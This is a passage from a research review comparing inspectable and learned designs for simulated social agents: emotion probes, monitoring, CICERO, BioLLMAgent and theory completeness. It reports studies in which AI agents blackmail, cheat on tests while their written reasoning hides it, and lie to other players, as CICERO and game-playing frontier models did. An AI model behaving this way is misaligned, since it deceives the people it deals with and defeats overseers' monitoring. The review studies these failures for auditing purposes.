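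Other studies have found emotion directions in open models, though the evidence is weaker. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models with up to three billion weights, and all of them responded as expected. But the published figures measure activation of the target emotion, which we would expect to rise when steering adds that emotion's direction, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour than a count of blackmail attempts. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know which texts were steered agreed unanimously that the tone had shifted as intended between joy and anger. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity.

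### Setting a simulated person's appetite for risk

Social scientists need finer control than this. Fan and colleagues compared prompts, probes and a sparse autoencoder as ways of adjusting simulated people. In their lottery game, an agent chooses between 50 units of play money for certain and a 50% chance of a larger prize. A prize of 100 makes the two options equal on average, so an agent is risk-averse if it starts gambling only at prizes above 100 and risk-seeking if it starts at prizes below 100.

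| Method | Prize at which agents switch to the gamble |
|---|---|
| No intervention | About 125 |
| Prompt: "barely risky" | No change |
| Prompt: "slightly risky" | 20–25 |
| Examples with reasoning, from none to all of them risky | 97–101 |
| Two risk features raised, moderate strength | About 75 |
| Two risk features raised, greater strength | 65–70 |
| Steering along a probe's direction | Any chosen value from about 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2 |

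A researcher who wants agents that switch at 80 would struggle to find the right adverb, but could choose a steering strength. The ambitious traits in the prisoner's dilemma lacked this precision, since changing the format could affect behaviour more than changing the personality.

However, it is less clear what Fan and colleagues were controlling. They trained the probe on the agent's own choices as the prize varied, counting the gamble as high risk-taking and the certain option as low. The probe classified 82% of new trials in the preference games correctly, but it could have done this by detecting a large prize, or by detecting that the network was about to choose the gamble. Steering along such a direction would move the switching point precisely without changing anything like an attitude to risk. A stricter test would apply the same direction to a different decision, such as whether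 to leave a secure job.

The second game has a similar problem. Another player proposes how to split 100 units, and if the agent refuses, both get nothing. Fan and colleagues labelled acceptance as high altruism, but a purely selfish player would also accept a small offer, since the alternative is nothing. The direction they call altruism might just as well represent greed. Steering shifted the lowest offer the agent would accept to between 30 and 60, which is useful control over how it plays, whichever trait the direction represents.

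Good prompts competed well with steering in this second game. Examples with written reasoning moved the threshold gradually from about 10 to 40. Prompting also improved creativity more than the sparse autoencoder did. When agents listed uses for a brick, asking them to reason first raised their average score by 1.52 points on a ten-point scale, while raising three creativity features lowered it by 0.23. Probes did better than the autoencoder but only partly reached their targets. Agents scored about 8.2 when the target was 9, and about 4.0 when it was 3.

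The autoencoder was more useful for inspection. The company Goodfire had trained it on layer 50 of the network's 80 layers and used Claude to label its 65,536 features. In the lottery, the strongest feature concerned decisions based on probabilities, which fits the task, but another of the top ten concerned refusing an unethical request. Fan and colleagues suggest that this might point to an ethical side of gambling, or that the autoencoder might pick out features that people would consider irrelevant. The second explanation seems more likely, since one of the strongest features in the brick task was the Russian word for brick. A researcher can use such a list for ideas, but would need to steer the features to find out which ones affect the choice.

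### What an auditor gains

These tools require access to the network's weights or at least its activations, so an outsider who can only send messages to a closed model cannot run a probe on it. Tak and colleagues used open models, as did Fan and colleagues, and Sofroniew and colleagues worked at the company that made the model they studied. Fan and colleagues say that hundreds of labelled examples are enough to train a probe, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs a very large collection of activations.

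Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the Claude study, proposes using emotion directions for monitoring. A rise in desperation could prompt a closer look at what the agent is doing. The same signal might cover many kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. But when misbehaviour is rare, a moderately accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 conversations go wrong and a probe classifies 82% of both good and bad conversations correctly, it will catch about eight of the bad ones and wrongly flag about 178 of the good ones. An auditor would have to read about 186 conversations to find those eight.

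A low desperation reading would not rule out blackmail or shortcuts either. Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other representations probably contribute to both, and an agent could take a shortcut for reasons unrelated to desperation. The model may also encode emotion in a form that a simple probe misses, as in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B.

In EMA, a hand-built agent, controllability is whatever the program's rule calculates, and later rules use only that value, so an auditor can learn its whole definition by reading the code. A direction inside a language model, by contrast, is an estimate of something the network learned. Different stories would have given a somewhat different direction for "desperate", and removing that direction might leave traces of the concept elsewhere. Editing EMA can also have several effects, but an auditor can trace them through the rules. With a language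 model, the auditor has to think of each possible side effect and test for it.

However, a discovered variable can reveal connections that its makers did not plan. Nobody at Anthropic wrote a rule connecting failed software tests to desperation, yet the desperation direction grew stronger as the agent kept failing and weakened once its shortcut passed. A readable program contains only the connections its author put there, so they will not surprise anyone who has read the code carefully, though they may be wrong about people, as the bird scene showed.

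### Written reasons as an audit trail

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an auditor can read it without access to the weights. This reasoning may be inaccurate, just as the language-model John's explanation of his exit may be.

A model's written reasoning is still useful evidence. In OpenAI's study *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more advanced model during programming tasks and looked for attempts to cheat the tests. It caught cheating much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The advanced model often wrote plainly in its reasoning that it intended to get around the task.

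The Claude experiments show how such a monitor can fail. When researchers steered against calm, the agent used capital letters and openly asked whether it was supposed to cheat as it cheated. When they steered towards desperation, it took the same kind of shortcut, but its reasoning read as composed and methodical. The text mentioned the formula the agent was using, so a careful programmer could have spotted the shortcut, but nothing in the text pointed to the added desperation.

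Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. From the start of the run to the end, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

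Over the same run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating was declining. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating were about as frequent at the end as at the start, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the drop in the first run. Even at the start of the first run, about one in nine shortcuts went unmentioned in the text.

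Developers therefore have a reason not to train a model on what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic similarly warns that a model trained not to express emotion may learn to conceal it. The same caution probably applies to probes. If a developer trained an agent until its desperation reading stayed low, the agent might become calmer, or the network might come to represent desperation in a way the probe no longer detects. The developer would need a test that was not used in training to determine which had happened.

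## Agents that join explicit decision rules to a language model

A designer can use a formula or a planning program to make an agent's decisions, rather than searching for them inside a language model, and use the model for a smaller task. The assisted FAtiMA toolkit and Tang and Törnberg's simulations use a model only to help write the rules. A hybrid agent also uses the model's output when it acts or speaks.

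Three published agents divide the work between decision rules and a language model in different ways. *BioLLMAgent* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name, a simulated gambler for psychiatric research. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents CICERO, Meta's player of a board game about negotiation. *An Appraisal-Based Chain-of-Emotion Architecture for Affective Language Model Game Agents* (Croissant, Schofield and colleagues, 2023) describes a game character.

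| Agent | What makes the decision | What the language model does | What an auditor can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLLMAgent | A formula | Supplies one number per option, in advance | Every term in the formula |
| CICERO | A planning program | Writes messages to suit the plan | The planned moves behind each message |
| Chain-of-emotion character | The language model | Describes the character's feelings, then writes the reply | The description |

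### One choice in the Iowa Gambling Task

BioLLMAgent plays the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw 100 cards from four decks to earn as much as possible. Decks A and B pay more per card but lose money in the long run, while C and D pay less but make money. Half the cards in A and C bring a loss, as do one in ten in B and D. Deck B is therefore tempting, and according to *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns*, many people prefer it until they suffer a large loss.

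The readable half of the agent is an existing psychological model called Outcome-Representation Learning. It keeps three numbers for each deck. Expected value (EV) tracks how much the deck pays, and expected frequency (EF) tracks how often it wins. Both change after each card much as in the Rescorla–Wagner model, but with separate learning rates for gains and losses. Perseveration (PS) is high if the player has just chosen the deck. The model adds them up:

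learned utility = EV + β_F × EF + β_P × PS

The weights β_F and β_P differ between people. *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task* explains that a person with both weights at zero considers only expected value.

To obtain the other half, the researchers have a language model play the whole task in a role, for instance as someone who has had cognitive behavioural therapy. On each trial the model gives a probability for every deck. The program averages these over the session, subtracts the mean and rescales the result, which leaves one fixed number per deck, positive if the model favours it. This number is the prior. The agent then combines the two halves:

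combined utility = (1 − ω) × learned utility + ω × prior

P(deck) = exp(θ × combined utility) / Σ exp(θ × combined utility)

Here ω is the weight of the language model, and θ describes how consistently the agent picks the best-looking deck.

Suppose a player has won several times in a row on deck B and has not yet drawn the deck's large loss. The figures below are illustrative, with β_F = 0.5, β_P = 0.2 and θ = 2.

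| Deck | EV | EF | PS | Learned utility | Prior | Chance if ω = 0 | Chance if ω = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | 10% | 8% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1 | 58% | 30% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | +1 | 12% | 24% |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 21% | 38% |

Zuo and colleagues set ω to 0.25, which gives deck B a combined utility of 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. Deck D has a combined utility of 0.625 and becomes the most likely choice.

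An auditor can separate the effect of experience from the effect of advice in every choice, and can recalculate the choice for another value of ω without running the language model again. Nobody can say exactly why the model produced those four priors, but they stay fixed for the whole session, so the auditor has no later model outputs to check. This also means the model cannot respond to anything that happens during play. BioLLMAgent produces no dialogue, so it cannot say anything that contradicts its state.

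### Its fit to people and its simulated therapy

Zuo and colleagues used six public datasets with 350 participants, including users of heroin and amphetamine. Their most impressive figure, an average correlation of 0.97 when using GPT-4o, compares the hybrid agent with the learning model alone, not with people. In that test, they prompted GPT-4o to choose evenly among the decks. If it does so exactly, all four priors are zero and the combined utility is 0.75 times the learned one. The agent then ranks the decks as before and chooses a little more randomly, as if θ had fallen from 2 to 1.5, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed.

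The reported measure of fit to human choices is mean squared deviation, where lower is better. At each model's best setting, it was 1.00 with GPT-4o, 1.59 with DeepSeek, 6.81 with Gemma 3 27B and 9.94 with Llama 3.2 3B. The ranking leaves out the learning model on its own, so it doesn't show whether adding a language model brought the agent closer to people. It may mostly measure how well each language model follows instructions. Llama chose almost entirely from one deck without the instruction to choose evenly, and adding the instruction changed little.

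Tests of parameter recovery give more useful evidence, and they show that a parameter with a clear meaning can still be hard to measure. Researchers simulate players with known parameters, estimate those parameters from the simulated choices and compare the estimates with the true values. The average correlation was 0.92 for the weight on perseveration and 0.87 for the weight on winning often, but only 0.68 for the learning rate for gains. Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so less than half the variation in the estimated learning rate reflects real differences between players.

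Recovery also worsens once ω exceeds 0.3, yet Zuo and colleagues consider 0.30 to 0.40 the most beneficial range for the clinical groups, whose parameters psychiatrists would most like to know.

They chose a weighted sum partly because it is easy to interpret, although it scored 0.967 in their comparison and multiplying the two halves scored 0.991. The paper describes these scores as correlations in one place and as rates of good choices in another, so the gap is at best a rough measure of how much performance they gave up for interpretability.

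For the simulated therapy, Zuo and colleagues warned the language model in its prompt that large immediate rewards often hide long-term losses, and told it to favour decks with stable, positive outcomes. Agents in all six datasets then chose decks C and D more often, especially agents based on people with addictions. But the formula adds this advice to every choice, so the agents were bound to improve, as in the worked example. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept, not evidence that therapy works.

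Zuo and colleagues also simulated a community of 100 connected agents and gave it a "health score", which is the share of cards drawn from the good decks if the net score has its usual meaning. The score was 0.70 without treatment, 0.75 when the worst 20 agents received therapy and 0.95 when all 100 received education. They hypothesise that educating everyone may work better than targeted treatment. However, the score rose by 0.05 with 20 agents treated and by 0.25 with 100, which is the same gain per treated agent. Giving therapy to the 20 best-connected agents lowered the score to 0.63, and a real policy-maker would want to know why.

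### CICERO's plans and its messages

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and no rule makes them keep their promises. CICERO's planner predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, then picks the move with the highest value of

expected result + 0.003 × ln τ

where τ is the probability, according to a model trained on human games, that a person would make this move after the same conversation. Suppose CICERO has agreed not to attack a neighbour. Keeping the agreement has an expected result of 0.29 and τ = 50%, while attacking has 0.30 and τ = 1%. The totals are 0.288 and 0.286, so CICERO keeps its word. If attacking were worth 0.31, the total would be 0.296 and CICERO would attack. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a promise carries weight in the planner without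 binding it.

The program then gives the dialogue model an intent, which consists of the moves it plans for itself and those it wants from the other player. The dialogue model, which has 2.7 billion weights, writes a message to match. To train it to do this, the researchers used another model to label messages from human games with the moves they implied. They trained the labelling model only on conversations that seemed truthful, because human players often bluff.

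CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than once.

CICERO's messages usually matched its plans, but not always. Experts judged draft messages in 126 situations and found 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents. A filter then removed drafts that contradicted the intent. In a separate test, it caught 65% of the messages it should have caught and discarded 24% of all messages. As a rough estimate from these figures, about 71 of every 1,000 drafts would contradict the plan. The filter would remove 46 of them along with 194 consistent ones, and 25 of the remaining 760 messages, or 3%, would still contradict the plan. CICERO sent about 130 messages per game, so about four per game would be inconsistent unless its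 other filters caught some. Bakhtin and colleagues confirm that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

CICERO's messages could also become false after it sent them. It recalculated its intents every time it sent or received a message, so it could make a sincere promise to one player and then change its plan after talking to another.

### Whether CICERO was honest and persuasive

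Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this with examples from its games, including a commitment that CICERO never intended to keep and a broken non-aggression agreement with Russia. After a ten-minute outage in another game, CICERO explained its absence with a false story that implied it had a girlfriend.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how common such behaviour was. They ran 24 games between people and copies of CICERO, and CICERO won 20. People entered their planned moves before negotiating, and the researchers took CICERO's from its logs. They counted persuasion as successful if a player made a suggested move that was not in their plan.

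| | CICERO to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts at persuasion | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |

CICERO seems to have broken commitments less often than the human players did, but they suspected it twice as often as they suspected each other. The players knew a program was taking part and could usually identify it by the end, so their suspicion may have had little to do with what it wrote. The figures for broken commitments are also uncertain, because only about half the messages the automatic detector flagged were actual broken commitments. The detector compared messages with individual moves, so it could miss a betrayed alliance.

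The two accounts are compatible, since a low rate still allows serious cases. The story about the girlfriend also shows a limit of the design. CICERO's intents contained only moves, so a filter that compared messages with moves could not detect that this message was false, and the plan could still be correct.

CICERO's messages may not have mattered much to its success. Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of CICERO play each other with full language, with messages about moves only, or with random messages from old games. The best of these conditions added 0.2 territories (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) says their study suggests that specialised training in communication matters less than researchers had thought. But copies of CICERO were harder to persuade than people were, so messages may have mattered more in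 the league where CICERO played people.

CICERO's explicit plan made this research easier. An auditor with the logs can check whether a promise matched the move CICERO was planning when it sent the message. Explaining the plan is harder, because the values and predictions behind it come from neural networks.

### An appraisal in writing

Croissant and colleagues let the language model decide what the character says, but had it write down an intermediate step first. The player meets Chibitea, a long-term partner, in a café and has to end the relationship. After each message from the player, the program asks GPT-3.5 to describe briefly how Chibitea feels and why. It stores this description and includes it in the next prompt, which asks for Chibitea's reply. The stored descriptions form the "chain of emotion".

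The researchers compared this version with one that remembered only the conversation and one that remembered nothing. They first gave GPT-3.5 a 42-question psychological test about what someone would feel in a given situation. It answered 24 questions correctly without memory, 31 with its earlier answers in the prompt, and 35 when it also appraised each situation first. Thirty people then played all three versions of the game.

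| Average rating | No memory | Memory | Chain of emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions were natural | 4.43 | 4.89 | 5.71 |
| Sensitive to others' feelings | 5.14 | 5.39 | 6.25 |
| Reacted to the player's input | 5.43 | 6.29 | 6.54 |
| Behaviour was human-like | 4.82 | 5.36 | 5.75 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but those on the other nine questions were not. With twelve questions and p-values of 0.03 to 0.04, chance could account for some of the gain. The paper gives the scale as 0 to 6, which must be a mistake because some averages exceed 6. The ratings measure believability. The study did not test a version that wrote some other text before replying, so something other than the appraisal itself may have caused the gain.

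A written appraisal is easier for an auditor to read than a probe. However, EMA's emotion rules must use the stored appraisal, whereas here the appraisal is just more text in the prompt, and no part of the program checks that the reply follows from it. If John worked this way, his next line could be an insult even if his appraisal stated that he was disappointed but determined to stay polite.

### When words or actions depart from the state

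Croissant and colleagues did not compare the replies with the appraisals, so it is unknown how often this happens in chain-of-emotion agents. Related experiments suggest that a statement in a prompt controls a model's output only loosely.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared what three open models said about behaviour in the Trust Game with how they simulated it. In this game, a player decides how much of $10 to send to a stranger, who receives triple the amount and may return some of it. The models were asked how traits such as age affect the amount people send, then played 50 different characters. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the stated ranking and the simulated behaviour was 0.50. It rose to 0.80 when the prompt repeated the model's own beliefs, but when the prompt contained slightly altered beliefs instead,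 their correlation with behaviour was only 0.30. For Gemma 2 27B, repeating the model's own beliefs reduced the correlation from 0.40 to about zero. These are small, older models, but a designer who writes beliefs into a prompt should test whether the agent acts on them.

A numerical state has the same problem if it reaches the model as text. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, kept an agent's mood outside a model with seven billion weights. After each turn, a program scores the tone of the exchange and updates the mood:

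change = μ × previous change + (1 − μ) × (tone − mood)

new mood = mood + change

If a neutral agent with no previous change has an exchange scored −0.8, its mood drops to −0.8 when μ = 0 but only to −0.16 when μ = 0.8. In a scripted conversation that turned hostile and then friendly, the mood recovered in all five runs at each of these settings and in none at μ = 0.95. An auditor can recompute every value from the log. But Subaharan measured recovery only in the mood variable and checked the effect on wording only informally, so the log could record a recovered mood while the agent's replies remained hostile.

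Some departures from a stated intention are planned. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six repeated games, writing a private plan and making a public announcement before each action. Agents that broke an announcement had usually written in their private plan that they would, and in the conditions with the most deception this was true in more than 90% of cases. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. An auditor could have predicted most of the broken announcements from the private plans, but would have been misled by the announcements alone.

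An agent may also describe its actions wrongly. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another trial, it called mutual defection "cooperation". An auditor should therefore record the option an agent chose rather than rely on the agent's name for it.

### Which controls belong outside the model

In *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) propose a general design for agents that have to maintain a social role. They consider a label such as "caregiver" too vague to guide behaviour, so they want a structured description of the role. Its stable core covers values, responsibilities and boundaries, and its changing part covers current priorities and relationships. The language model interprets situations and remains central to deliberation, working alongside planning modules and constraint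 mechanisms. Memory, relationships, commitments, norms and the state of the environment can be stored outside the model, and the program puts a current selection of them into the prompt at each step. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments.

An external store of commitments adds information to the model's prompt, but the Trust Game results suggest that a model may not act on what its prompt contains. A constraint in code can block an action whatever the model writes. For example, if John has eaten his soup and the store records that he hasn't paid, a rule can block the action "leave" until he pays, and an auditor can verify this by reading the rule.

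The same rule cannot stop John from telling the waiter that he has already paid. To stop him, the program would have to recognise the claim in his sentence and compare it with the store. Recognising claims in free text usually takes another learned component, which will miss some of them, as CICERO's filter did. Woebot's output checks have the same weakness wherever they go beyond a list of banned words.

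## Why inspectable designs tend to behave less realistically

All three hybrid agents use a language model for work that would be difficult to write as rules, such as wording a message to an ally. A general argument suggests that this difficulty is unavoidable, and that any agent simple enough to inspect leaves out much of what people do. It has three premises:

1. Realistic social behaviour depends on many weak regularities that vary with context.
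2. People cannot put much of what they know about social life into words, so they cannot write it as rules.
3. A person can follow only a limited number of interacting parts.

If these claims are true, a design can stay inspectable only by leaving a lot out. Parts of this argument appear in *Towards Explainable Social Agent Authoring tools*.

The premises do not establish how much realism is lost, and few designers would worry about a loss of 2%. The argument also has a gap, because people cannot easily write rules from knowledge they cannot put into words, but a computer might find the same regularities in data and express them in a readable form.

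### Measuring what a theory leaves out

A theory's error alone doesn't show how much it has missed, because some behaviour is unpredictable from the available information. If people give different answers to the same question, no theory that uses only the question can predict them all. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a theory with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information:

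completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

The naive error comes from a simple guess, such as treating all options as equally likely. Suppose the guess has an error of 0.50, the theory 0.30 and the best possible prediction 0.25. The theory removes 0.20 of the 0.25 that any prediction could remove, so it is 80% complete. Measured against perfect prediction, which would remove all 0.50, it would score only 40%.

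Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best achievable error with a lookup table that has one row for each distinct question. They fill each row with the average or most common answer in one part of the data, then test these predictions on the rest. The table contains no theory, but it works well if many people have answered each question.

They tried this on three tasks. In the first, people stated the guaranteed payment they would value as much as a lottery. In the second, they chose a move in a game they had not played before. In the third, they made up sequences of eight coin flips, and the theory had to predict the last flip from the first seven.

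| Task and theory | Naive error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Lotteries, prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Coin flips, tendency to avoid streaks | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Expected utility theory allows a second $100 to be worth less to a person than the first, but assumes that people weigh each outcome by its actual probability. Prospect theory also allows for people misjudging probabilities, which accounts for nearly all of its advantage here. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other. The coin-flip figure is rough because the theory's gain over guessing is about as large as the standard error of that gain.

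A readable theory can therefore capture almost everything predictable in one task and very little in another. Even 95% completeness is a limited achievement, because it covers only what can be predicted from a lottery's description. When Fudenberg and colleagues also sorted participants into three groups by their answers to a few other lotteries, the lookup table's error fell to about 55, though on a somewhat different set of answers. A simulated person based on the original theory would match the average well but have no individual character.

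The score also depends on what the theory has to predict. The cognitive hierarchy model's 68% completeness is for predicting which move a player will make. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) tested the model on how often people choose each move, using a slightly different set of games, and found a completeness of 44%. The second task is closer to realism, which includes the spread of human behaviour as well as the most common response.

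A theory may also score well because it could have fitted almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure this with a companion figure, restrictiveness. They generate random data sets that obey only basic requirements, such as that people prefer more money to less. They then fit the theory to each data set and divide its error by the naive error. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. A value near 0 means the theory can fit nearly anything, and a value near 1 means it fits the random data hardly better than the naive guess does.

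| Theory | Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory, probability weighting only | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 44% | 0.92 |
| Noisy one-step reasoning | 1 | 73% | 0.93 |
| Noisy cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 73% | 0.82 |

Prospect theory can fit most of the invented data fairly well with only three adjustable numbers, so its success on real data is less impressive than 95% suggests. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) reduces this advantage of flexible theories by drawing a theory's parameters at random, instead of fitting them to people's answers, and averaging the resulting errors.

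The games contain a small counterexample to the usual trade-off. In the noisy one-step reasoning model, players expect their opponent to move at random and tend to choose the move with the highest expected payoff. This model is simpler than the cognitive hierarchy model, rules out slightly more possible behaviour and predicts actual behaviour much better.

However, restrictiveness is different from readability. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) points out that a single fixed prediction rule is as restrictive as possible. A neural network with fixed weights is such a rule, but nobody can read it. Prospect theory is flexible, yet a psychologist can explain what each of its three parameters means.

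### What a theory gains when its constraints are relaxed

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tested how much human choices depend on context. They collected people's choices between two gambles in almost 10,000 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They then trained neural networks constrained by a theory's assumptions, and removed those assumptions step by step.

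| What the model may do | Problems in which it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| Learn how people value payoffs, but take probabilities at face value | 81.41% |
| Also learn how people misjudge probabilities | 82.33% |
| Choose between two versions of each of these, depending on both gambles | 84.15% |
| Anything | 84.81% |

Removing all the assumptions gained 3.4 percentage points. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. For example, someone might like a sure $10 more when the alternative is a gamble that could lose money. This supports the premise that behaviour varies with context.

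The study gives less support to the idea that behaviour depends on many weak regularities. The model in the third row, which Peterson and colleagues call a mixture of theories, has two curves for the value of money, two for probabilities, and a fixed probability that someone will pick a gamble that is worse in every respect. By the study's main measure, the size of its errors, the model predicted new problems as well as the unconstrained network did, so a few curves described most of the context effects.

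Part of the mixture model is still opaque, since two neural networks determine how much of each curve it uses in a given problem. The researchers found that the highest payoff, the lowest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which value curve the model would use. This summary helps, but an auditor who wanted the exact rule would find only the networks' weights.

The amount of data also made a big difference. With only as many problems as earlier experiments had used, theories written by people beat the learned models, which did better only with more data. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because there was too little data to justify more complex ones. If so, readable theories leave things out partly because data was scarce, and not only because human understanding is limited.

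Results are mixed for games, which are closer to social life than gambles are. Liang reviews studies in which readable theories predicted the average rate of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma about as well as machine learning did. Machine learning was far better at predicting people's first moves in other games and how they change their moves over repeated rounds. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games and also found that a deep network predicted choices better than the leading theories did. The researchers then modified the network to get an interpretable model of the players.

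### Knowledge that people cannot state

An experienced waiter may sense that a customer is about to complain without being able to explain why. Much social knowledge is plausibly like this, but people may be able to state more of it than the argument assumes.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an older study in which Hillel Einhorn showed pathologists biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease. The pathologists described the features they considered important and predicted how long each patient would live. A statistical formula that combined their descriptions was far more accurate than their own predictions, so they knew which features to look for but were poor at combining them.

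Designers of social agents could use the same division of labour. In Comme il Faut, authors write both the considerations, such as "the two are on bad terms", and their weights. They could instead write only the considerations and let an algorithm estimate the weights from records of real encounters. The agent would be just as readable, but an auditor would also have to ask where the records came from.

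People can also recognise a regularity that they would not have thought of. Liang describes a study by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan of how judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. An algorithm predicted these decisions from mugshots, and a second program generated pairs of faces that differed mainly in the predicted risk of detention. People who compared the faces were able to put into words a pattern that had been hidden in the algorithm. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked "well-groomed" or "heavy-faced".

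Liang gives a similar example from a game that people played repeatedly. A standard theory of learning was only about 30% complete. Researchers examined which variables the machine-learning models relied on and found that players mentally sorted their moves into two classes and avoided repeating moves from the same class. Adding this habit to the theory made it match the best machine-learning model.

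In both cases, as with Centaur and the rule about product ratings, the opaque model came first and the description in words came afterwards. The method therefore needs a lot of data, and a person has to interpret each discovery. It weakens the premise that people can't write their social knowledge as rules, but writing those rules still takes a lot of work.

### How many parts a person can follow

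An agent with three yes-or-no beliefs can be in eight states, and an author can list them on a card with John's action next to each. Each additional belief doubles the list, so the twenty beliefs in the Comme il Faut example had 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A reader who needed ten seconds per state would take 121 days of nonstop reading to get through them all.

How the beliefs interact matters more than how many there are. Suppose the twenty beliefs form four groups of five, and each group controls a separate decision, such as what John orders or how politely he speaks. Each decision then depends on five beliefs, which have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the reader has to check 4 × 32 = 128 cases. This takes about 21 minutes.

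Context-dependent behaviour undermines this arrangement. If John's politeness and his order each also depend on everything that affects the other, those two groups merge into one with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the total rises from 128 to 1,088. The more the author lets one part of John's life influence another, as happens with real people, the less a reader can consider separately. The strongest part of the argument is that the same interactions make the agent both realistic and hard to follow.

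But an auditor can check the states with a program. At 10,000 states per second, it can go through all 1,048,576 in under two minutes and report every one in which John insults the waiter. This gives the auditor a complete answer about any single decision, even if no person could have predicted it. Long sequences of decisions are harder to cover, and with forty beliefs the same check would take about three and a half years. Still, the limits of human attention restrict simulatability more than auditability.

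### Adding a learned part to a readable theory

Plonsky and colleagues ran an open contest that compared theory, machine learning and combinations of the two on equal terms. Twenty teams submitted models, which they developed on 210 choice problems and then used to predict people's choices in 60 new ones. In each problem, people chose repeatedly between two options with different payoffs, with feedback after the first few choices.

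| Entry | Rank | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning with a behavioural theory inside | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best behavioural theory without machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
| Machine learning without any theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The last column shows how many people a researcher would have to observe for their average choice to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. The second entry was not significantly worse than the winner, so leaving out machine learning barely reduced predictive accuracy here.

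Both top entries built on BEAST, a hand-written theory in which people respond to average payoffs and try to avoid options they would often regret. The choice of theory affected scores much more than adding machine learning did. On problems without feedback, BEAST scored 15.2 alone and 16.8 with a learned model added. The better of two versions of prospect theory scored 7.2 alone and 7.6 with the same addition. A designer whose readable agent behaves unrealistically may therefore gain more from a better theory than from a neural network.

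The winning model used 38 variables, and Plonsky and colleagues consider it impractical to analyse how it worked. They propose explaining its predictions through BEAST instead, because the two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.963. BEAST therefore accounts for about 93% of the variation in the model's predictions (0.963 squared). An auditor would be most interested in the other 7%, where the model departed from BEAST.

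*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the study's final version, recommends building on behavioural theory "even in data-rich settings". Plonsky and colleagues report that the winning model also outperforms deep learning models on large data sets. Peterson and colleagues had found that BEAST alone fell behind their best network as the data grew, so the learned part seems to help more when there is enough data to train it.

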